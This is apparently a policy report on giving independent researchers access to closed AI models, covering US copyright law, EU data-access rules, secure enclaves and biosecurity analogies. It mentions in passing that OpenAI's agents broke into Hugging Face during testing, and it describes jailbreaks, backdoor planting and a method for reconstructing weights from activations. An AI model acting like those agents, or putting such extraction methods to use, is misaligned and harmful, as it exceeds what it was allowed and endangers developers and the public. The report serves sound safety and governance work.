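In 1998, Congress passed section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress was mainly worried about piracy, but cars, pacemakers and voting machines also run on copyrighted programs, which manufacturers often encrypt. A researcher who breaks the encryption to look for a dangerous flaw may therefore violate the law without pirating anything.

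The act has two narrow exceptions for such work. One covers encryption research, but only if the researcher first makes a good-faith effort to get permission. The other covers security testing authorised by the computer's owner or operator, so it doesn't help researchers if the computer belongs to the company they are studying.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The first broad exemption for good-faith security research came in 2015. It covered consumer devices, cars, some medical devices and voting machines, but researchers had to wait a year before they could use most of it. The Librarian dropped the list of devices in 2018. In that same round, which the U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2017), the office began using a shorter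 procedure to renew unopposed exemptions, so supporters no longer had to prove their case from scratch.

The exemption is a poor model for AI because it requires the researcher to have lawfully acquired the device that runs the program, or to have authorisation from whoever owns or operates the computer. A researcher who wants to break a car's encryption can meet this condition by buying the car. A closed AI model runs on the developer's servers, so an exemption with the same wording would still let the developer decide who may study the model.

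There is some evidence that security researchers feared lawsuits. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a 2016 survey organised through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1% of biologists whom a patent had delayed, because the security researchers were describing what might deter them, while the biologists were reporting actual delays.

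The 60% figure also concerns telling the company about a flaw, which comes after the research. A researcher who fears a lawsuit might still find the flaw, then publish it without warning or keep quiet. The company would lose its chance to fix the problem first, so threatening to sue can hurt the company itself. But the survey relied on volunteers, who may have been more worried than most researchers, and it cannot show whether the 2015 exemption changed anyone's behaviour.

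### The petition for AI testers

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to look for built-in biases. The exemption would also have covered sharing the findings and the techniques behind them, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023).

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, academic researchers backed the petition, as did the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office calling for specific protections for AI research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the NTIA supported an exemption similar to the one for security research.

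The Copyright Office rejected the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems was important, but found that the harms supporters described came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address them. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), a Copyright Office official says the refusal was not a judgement on the underlying policy.

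The office's reasoning was more useful to researchers than its decision. The office said that three common techniques do not, by themselves, violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. A company that threatened to sue a researcher under section 1201 for any of these would now have a weak case, although a court could disagree with the office.

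Perlmutter had identified the same problem that geneticists encountered with mice. Even if the law doesn't prohibit a banned researcher from opening a new account, the company can close that one too.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security, and that other anti-hacking laws may apply. If a phone maker ships a small AI model in encrypted form, a researcher who decrypts it to find a security flaw could rely on the existing exemption, but one who decrypts it to test for racial discrimination probably could not. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so if Musser is right that copyright doesn't cover weights, the section might not prohibit breaking a lock on the weights alone. But the phone would normally store the model together with ordinary software, which copyright does cover.

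The office's reading removes one worry for the university team about using prompts to draw out a model's raw reasoning, but even an exemption would not have given the team any activations.

AI testers can next seek an exemption in the round that the U.S. Copyright Office opened in June 2026. The office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research but not AI testing, which has no exemption to renew. A new one would have to come from the ten classes the office has drawn up for new, expanded or disputed exemptions. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and any exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. AI testers who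 lost in 2024 will therefore have waited three years for another decision, and by then developers will have replaced most of the models the testers wanted to examine.

### Applying for a platform's data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act directly addresses the problem Perlmutter described. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that researchers previously depended on the platforms' voluntary programmes, which limited what they could study.

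The article gives researchers two routes to platform data. Since 2023 they have been able to ask a platform directly for publicly visible data, such as posts, in a form that suits large studies. Since October 29, 2025, they have also been able to apply to a national regulator for data the platform keeps private. Successful applicants become vetted researchers only for the project in their application.

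*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an early attempt to use the second route. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for some public posts that were hard to collect and private material such as reported content and TikTok's internal rules for moderators.

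The research team applied on October 28, the day the online portal opened. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot project on the procedure. The team chose to send the application to the Dutch regulator, whose view was only advisory. The Irish regulator made the decision under Irish administrative law because TikTok's European base is in Ireland. It refused the application on February 19, 2026, at about the 80-working-day limit, because the team had met only two of seven conditions.

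The conditions in the table come from Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The last column applies them to the university team.

| Condition | TikTok team | University team studying a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | Failed | Should pass, but most of the *Reasoning Theater* team would not |
| Independent of commercial interests | Failed | May have to explain free credits or past work for a developer |
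| Discloses its funding | Passed | Should pass |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Failed | Easier if activations stay on the developer's machines |
| Needs the data and the time it asks for | Failed | Must explain why open-weight models are not enough |
| Studies a systemic risk in the EU | Passed | Uncertain, since the act's list concerns harms such as illegal content and damage to elections |
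| Will publish its results free of charge | Failed, over data protection | Should pass, since its test needs no personal data |

Some applications seem to have failed because of paperwork. All three researchers worked full-time at universities, but their proof was in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for writing the application like a bid for a research grant. They concluded that it was a legal filing, which needed the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the beginning. They also defend the strictness of the process, because the data can expose Europe's "deepest vulnerabilities in the digital space".

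Once an applicant passes, the regulator sends the platform a *reasoned request* for the data, as Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains. The platform can ask for changes, and disputes can go to mediation or to court. The act gives the platform 15 days to object, on only two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would create serious risks to its security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that objects must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides, and can later withdraw the researchers' access if they break its terms.

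The regulator also chooses how researchers receive the data, which may mean working in a secure environment instead of downloading a copy. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, platforms publish catalogues of the data they hold and suggest how to provide access. The catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data not listed in them.

### The first year

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators received 49 applications under the Digital Services Act in the first seven months. Most were for data from social media companies, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg on September 16 that regulators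 had approved none. Almost four years after the act became law, therefore, no studies had used private data obtained this way.

Part of the delay is probably temporary. The first applicants had little guidance, and regulators have good reason to be careful when a platform may challenge their first approval in court. But the vast majority of applications go to the Irish regulator, because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland. Weller said that regulators often go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each one.

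So far, the seed companies' voluntary licences compare well with the European procedure. Monsanto signed its agreement with the US Department of Agriculture 18 months after the entomologists complained. But a company can grant access quickly when it chooses the terms. The European procedure is meant for research that a platform would rather not allow, and nobody knows yet how well it works when a platform is determined to refuse.

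The European figures suggest that fewer researchers would seek access to AI models than in the earlier example, which imagined 2,000 competing for 250 places at one developer. In Europe, researchers filed 49 applications in seven months, about two for each platform. The Irish regulator surveyed 116 researchers about their needs and plans in spring 2025, so interest was not much greater even before the difficulties became clear. AI may attract more applicants, and the paperwork must have discouraged some in Europe, but a new access office would probably not face thousands of requests in its first year.

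### The fine against X

The older route, for public data, has produced both research and penalties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee, who called the decision censorship, published a partly redacted copy in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reviews the evidence in the decision. Marsh and Seiling both work for groups that campaign for or monitor access to platform data, and X had refused one of those groups access, but most of what they report comes from the Commission's findings.

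For five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It named only three employees who reviewed them, all part-time. It sometimes kept researchers waiting more than a month but required them to reply within two weeks. It would also question an applicant about one point and then refuse the application on another. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. The access it offered successful applicants was equivalent to a product that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

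The Commission rejected most of X's reasons for refusing researchers access. It found that researchers using this route don't have to live in the EU, belong to an institution or pay. X had argued that a study must be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU, but the Commission found that a study of elections worldwide could qualify if it helped people understand risks to European elections.

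The Commission also ordered X to stop banning qualified researchers from *scraping*, or collecting public posts automatically without using the company's data service. Researchers do not need X's permission first, but X can still block a scraper it notices, and the researcher must then show that they qualify. A law on AI testing could follow this rule by voiding any term of service that forbids good-faith safety tests.

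Enforcement was slow. The duty took effect in 2023, the Commission announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, and it fined X 17 months later. X then had 90 working days to fix the problem, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Marsh and Seiling add that it is still unclear how a researcher can challenge a platform's unfounded refusal.

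Platforms under the same legal duty behave very differently. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Yet in October 2025 the Commission made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over researchers' access, which brought the number of platforms facing such findings to four, according to EU Reporter (2025). A company can approve most applicants and still give them poor data, so a regulator that counts approvals should also check what researchers receive.

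### ChatGPT as a search engine

Article 40 now covers an AI company. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The act has no category for AI services, and the Commission regards ChatGPT as what CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* calls a "hybrid service", because it can search the web as well as write answers. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), and its new duties include giving vetted researchers data, with safeguards for trade secrets.

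This gives outside researchers their first enforceable claim to private information about a leading AI product. They might ask for records of how often ChatGPT's filters intervene, or for a sample of anonymized conversations about an election. If OpenAI stores the raw reasoning behind past answers, they could also request some of it instead of trying to extract it with prompts.

Whether the team could get activations depends on what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the act nor its detailed rules defines "data", and argues that platforms use the gap to offer only anonymised, predefined sets of numbers. The Irish regulator describes the right as covering data that a platform holds. OpenAI holds the weights as a file on its machines, but the activations for the team's questions don't exist until someone runs the model on those questions.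 On a literal reading, the team would have a better claim to a copy of the model than to the activations, even though it needs only the activations and releasing the model would be dangerous.

OpenAI would certainly object that its model weights are a trade secret, and a regulator would be very unlikely to order their release. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does not clearly allow the regulator to order OpenAI to run a research team's test instead. A law on AI models should therefore list what researchers may do, such as reading activations or fine-tuning, instead of granting access to "data".

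The threshold is also a poor fit for safety research because it is based on the number of users. ChatGPT qualifies because it is popular, but a model with dangerous hacking abilities would not qualify if a company gave it only to a few hundred partners or to its own staff.

### Adapting the European right to closed models

The most useful part of Article 40 for a law on AI is the limited right to object. Nearly everything inside a closed model is a trade secret, so developers would object on that ground to almost every request. Article 40 requires a company that objects to propose an alternative, so the objection starts a negotiation about how researchers get access. The draft statute lets developers raise security concerns without proposing a solution, and it would be better if it required one.

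Catalogues would help too, if companies filled them in properly. Weller described the platforms' catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial, so researchers have to guess what a company records about its users. An AI developer's catalogue could list its model versions, its internal tests and the kinds of logs it keeps, which would help outsiders ask for internal documents like the ones METR used at Anthropic.

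Privacy would usually be a smaller obstacle to model access than to platform data access. The TikTok team wanted information about real people, and data protection was one reason the request was refused. A team that sends its own questions to a model and reads the activations handles no personal data unless it puts some in. However, a platform can provide a set of records once, while a team studying a model will want to change its questions after seeing the first results.

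Europe's experience also suggests that the draft statute's timetable is optimistic. The draft gives the access office 30 working days to decide, and the university team in the earlier example published on day 110. If the office took 80 working days, as the Irish regulator did for the TikTok team, the university team would publish on day 160, about 32 weeks after applying. If the office refused the first application and took another 80 working days to decide on a corrected one, the team would publish after 48 weeks, even if it resubmitted immediately.

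A legislature could save much of that time by splitting the vetting in two. The office could approve a university once, for several years, after checking its security, contracts and conflict-of-interest rules. Each team would then only have to show that its question concerned a serious risk and that it needed the access it requested. The TikTok team failed partly on matters that its universities could have settled in advance for everyone who worked there. The office should also let applicants supply a missing document or translation without starting again, and let one application cover several developers, so that a team comparing three companies' models needs only one approval.

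The slow case against X is a reason to let researchers enforce the right themselves. Under Article 40, the Commission decides when to act against a platform, and it has many other things to investigate. The draft statute sends disputes to a tribunal that must rule within 20 working days. The tribunal could order a developer to open access by a set date and charge it for each day it was late, though it could not impose a fine as large as the one on X in that time. A researcher with a two-year grant would benefit more from such an order than from a large fine imposed after the grant had run out.

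## Whether model weights can be studied without being leaked

A tribunal could not undo a leak caused by researchers' access to a model, though it could correct an order that gave the developer too little time. The risk of a leak depends mostly on what researchers can take away, and several groups have built ways to study a model that limit this.

Model weights have already leaked from one research programme. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had approved, but the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and weak protections.

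### How risk rises with access

In their RUSI report, which Google supported, Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts to map the security risks of outside access. They describe seven:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
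- **Model manipulation:** someone makes a lasting change, such as planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the project ends.

The report's summary refers to six types of access, but its matrix has eight rows. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. "Medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. Four of the rows show the main pattern.

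| Type of access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Someone who can read a model's weights can copy it exactly, whereas someone limited to prompts can only train an imitation on its answers. Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, and prompting and viewing evaluation results the least risky. They rate the jailbreak risk from prompting as "high", but customers can already attempt jailbreaks, so letting researchers attempt them adds little risk.

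The row for reading internals is too broad to guide a law because it covers both weights and activations. Its high rating for theft is based on someone taking the weights directly, but the university team would read activations without ever opening the weights file.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. Staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops, but the report still argues against a blanket restriction on access. A bigger limitation is its focus on people who misuse access or make mistakes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a thief directing them, so a research law also needs to guard against what the model might do during a test.

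### Running the study on the developer's servers

The university team could work through an interface that exposes activations:

1. The team writes its code and tries it on an open-weight model.
2. The developer checks that the code does not copy weights or send out hidden data.
3. The developer's server runs the closed model on the team's questions, records activations from the chosen layers and trains the probes on them.
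4. A filter checks the results and releases only what the two sides agreed.

The same interface could let other researchers change activations or fine-tune a separate copy of the model. Customers would keep using the original, so a bad change would not affect them.

Researchers who took home enough activations could work out some of the weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of activations $x$ by a grid of weights $W$ to produce a new list, $y = Wx$. If both lists contain 8,000 numbers, someone could record 8,000 sufficiently different inputs as the columns of a grid $X$, record the matching outputs as $Y$, and calculate

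$$W = YX^{-1}$$

An attacker with a model's activations from immediately before and after the same step could recover the grid of weights used in that step. Four answers of 2,000 tokens each could supply enough examples. Many studies do not require both sets of activations, and the attacker would recover only one grid at a time. But the danger is more than theoretical, since Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who stole part of a commercial language model.

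The team can avoid most of this risk by leaving the activations on the server. Its main result could be the accuracy of its probes at each of 80 layers for each of ten stages of the reasoning, which is only 800 numbers.

A limit on exports would also slow down a thief. At one gigabyte a week, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 (671 gigabytes) would take about 13 years to smuggle out. Compression would shorten that time, and part of a model may be valuable by itself, so the developer would still need to inspect the exports.

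Stolen logins are harder to deal with. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A group can reach a model without obtaining its weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, session logs and logins that expire automatically. These are cheap compared with rebuilding a developer's servers, and they would help with every type of access.

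Researchers have tried the basic method on a recommendation system. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* reports that in 2023 the video site Dailymotion put private viewing data on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code with. Dailymotion reviewed the code, ran it on the real data and returned the results. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the private data, the two sides avoided a long legal review.

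That pilot involved a fixed set of records, which is much simpler than a language model's activations, so the university team would be using a plausible method that has had little use in practice.

### Working at the developer's office

A developer could also bring researchers into a secure room with no outside internet connection. The researchers could use the computers there to read activations or even inspect the weights, and staff would check anything the researchers wanted to take away. This would make remote theft harder and let researchers ask engineers about odd results.

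*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls on-site work "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". METR's visits to OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that developers can accommodate a few trusted people, but the visits did not test whether dozens of university teams could safely examine a model's internals.

Researchers would still leave with what they remembered. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes *clean teams*, whose members see confidential information but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. This could allow access for company researchers, such as most of the *Reasoning Theater* team. Their employer would have to keep them off competing products for a while, and a small firm might not be able to spare them.

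Travel and supervision would also limit the number of projects. If one room held four researchers and each project took two weeks, the room could host about 100 single-person projects in a 50-week year, but only 25 projects with teams of four. The university team doesn't need to inspect the weights, so giving it a place in the room would be wasteful if the remote interface worked.

### Sealing the model and the questions together

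Even on its own premises, a developer usually has to choose between showing researchers the model and seeing the questions they want to ask it. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer's memory, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. It can hold the secrets of both sides:

1. The developer and researchers agree on the code that will run.
2. The chip loads the code into the enclave and signs a certificate identifying it.
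3. Both sides check the certificate. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the researchers send their encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, describes a small trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined wrote that the practical feasibility of such methods "remains unproven". The partners used an old public model, GPT-2, and a public set of biology questions. Once they had loaded both into the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion weights, so that time is a poor guide to how long a current model would take.

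In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that outside organisations had tested a proprietary Gemini Flash-Lite model against confidential questions in the next pilot. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran a test in enclaves built from graphics processors. The enclaves hid the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from the testers, and hid the questions and the model's answers from Google.

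The pilot is good evidence that the method can work with a commercial model, but Flash-Lite is small, and the evaluators used only prompts and responses. OpenMined's announcement gives no figures for cost or slowdown. A developer could in principle approve code that trained probes inside the enclave, but the pilot did not test this.

The code is a weak point in the arrangement because researchers could use it to hide weights among the results if the developer cannot inspect it. But letting the developer inspect it may reveal what the researchers are looking for. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. That would be a sensible compromise for the university team, because the method is already public and the team mainly needs to stop the developer from training the model on its questions.

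A developer that cannot see researchers' questions cannot detect a researcher who is asking for help with a biological weapon or collecting answers to copy the model. The access office could approve the general subject in advance and limit the number of questions. It could also keep an encrypted record of the questions, which officials and an independent judge could open only together and only if they had grounds for suspicion.

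Enclaves can also leak through a *side-channel attack*, in which someone infers secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Hurel and colleagues list side channels among the risks of access to computing infrastructure, so researchers should not be able to inspect or control the machine that runs the enclave. Both sides also have to trust the chipmaker's certificate.

The available cost figures are only rough guides. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a philanthropic grant of $10,943,400 over two years for this work. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a sealed cloud service, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day. That review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform. These costs are largely fixed, so enclaves make more sense as a service shared by many research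 teams than as something a developer builds for one study.

### What biologists learned from anthrax

The United States already lets universities work with pathogens that could kill many people. The rules for this work began after Larry Wayne Harris, a man with ties to a white supremacist group, obtained plague bacteria in 1995. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that Harris used a fake letterhead to order three vials from a national collection. No law prohibited him from having them. Staff became suspicious when he called to complain that the order was delayed, and police later found the unopened vials in his car.

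At first, Congress regulated only transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, but the government knew only about those that had sent or received it since 1997. A 2002 law therefore required laboratories to register if they possessed any of the listed germs and toxins, which are called *select agents*.

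To register, a laboratory must describe its facilities and planned work and name everyone who will have access. Government inspectors visit before the work can start. The FBI checks each person's records, and clearance lasts three years. Laboratories also need approval to transfer a select agent. For the most dangerous agents, they need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing checks on whether staff are suitable.

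At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions, 36% of them academic, and 8,902 approved people. That year it approved 4,210 applications for individual access, including renewals, barred 18 people, and carried out 196 inspections. Nobody reported a theft. Of the nine reported losses, eight were record-keeping problems and one was an item that a laboratory recovered.

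This record is encouraging, but the lack of reported thefts does not prove there were none. A scientist could take a tiny sample and grow more, just as someone could copy a model and leave the original in place. Background checks also do little to stop a person with a clean record. Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory.

Registration can also be slow. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and the program approved one that dated from 2019. Some applicants may have caused their own delays. Still, if AI researchers had to wait that long, several generations of models would be released in the meantime, which strengthens the case for approving universities in advance.

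### How security affected research

Morse summarises a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules took effect. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a comparison.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
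| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella*, unregulated | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research became more expensive even without the rules. Allowing for the change in *Klebsiella* research, the cost of an anthrax paper rose by a factor of

$$\frac{17/3}{26/17} \approx 3.7$$

The same calculation for Ebola gives about 1.5. Even these adjusted figures may overstate the effect of security. Funding for bioterrorism research rose sharply after 2001, and some of it may have paid for expensive animal experiments or new laboratories. Morse also mentions that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants.

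The field did not shrink either. Papers on the two germs increased, more institutions took part, and new scientists joined, though many did not stay. International collaboration fell for anthrax but not for Ebola. The main lesson for AI is that strict security need not stop research if somebody pays for it, but it can greatly reduce how much research the same budget produces.

Some of the trouble came from applying the same controls to germs that posed very different risks. Advisers complained about this, and in 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous group. An AI law should make the same distinction from the start, with lighter security for retired models that are less capable than open-weight ones.

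### Who should pay

Morse cites a survey in which about 40% of select-agent researchers had used research money for required security upgrades. A rich university can afford this more easily than a small group, so security rules can determine who does research.

The draft statute already requires developers to pay for the interface, and they should pay for server security and enclaves too. Developers own the weights, can spread the cost over many projects, and need good security whether or not researchers visit. Hurel and colleagues likewise assign the technical controls to developers, but make most procedural and contractual controls a joint responsibility. A small developer could use a shared public facility instead of building its own.

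Governments should pay for background checks and the access office, and research grants should have a separate budget for security. The public benefits from independent research, and making universities pay would favour wealthy ones. Researchers would still bear the cost of following the rules, and those who broke them deliberately should face the penalties in the draft statute.

### What should stay closed

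No university needs its own copy of a current model with dangerous abilities for the kinds of study described here. Suppose 230 institutions, as many as the Select Agent Program registers, each had a copy and a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

$$1-(1-0.001)^{230} \approx 21\%$$

The 0.1% figure is invented, but small risks at many institutions add up. Supervised access keeps the weights with the developer, though each new login still adds some risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges developers' own security broadly adequate against criminal gangs and insiders, but not against attackers with the resources of a state.

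Researchers also should not be able to export unlimited activations or gradients. They should not connect a dangerous model without safeguards to the open internet, even if everyone involved is trustworthy. The accidents at OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute alone justify this rule. None of these restrictions would stop the university team's test, which doesn't need a copy or an internet connection.

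### A trial of the safeguards

A law should not open the newest models to hundreds of teams until someone has tried to break the safeguards. The first stage of testing could use an open-weight model, so that a leak would do no harm. Ten attacking teams would get access to the research interface and try to reconstruct the weights, extract a planted secret or keep using an account after it should have expired. Because the weights are public, the organisers could check exactly how much of them the attackers recovered.

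Meanwhile, ten honest teams would try to repeat published studies, including *Reasoning Theater*. Each would work once with a full copy of the model and once through the interface, in random order and on different sets of questions. The organisers would measure computing time, engineers' hours and whether the conclusions matched, because an interface that stopped every attack would be of little use if it prevented most of the research.

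Attackers matter because a quiet year would prove very little. If 250 projects finished without a leak, the rule of thumb used earlier would still allow a leak rate of up to

$$\frac{3}{250} = 1.2\%$$

per project. At that rate, one would expect three leaks in every 250 projects.

If the first stage went well, a developer could repeat it with a retired closed model and then admit 20 approved teams to a current one. The organisers should set the conditions for expansion in advance. For example, no attacker should recover a usable part of the model, at least eight of the ten honest teams should reach the same conclusions through the interface as with a full copy, and the median project should need no more than two weeks of an engineer's time. If the interface failed on security, wider access to current models should wait. If the only problem was that projects took too much of engineers' time,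 the law could start with fewer places.

NIST, the US standards agency, is already working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results for voluntary standards. It could run such a trial if developers agreed to take part. Developers should not control the report, because one that wanted to keep its models closed could publicise the successful attacks and leave out the studies that worked.
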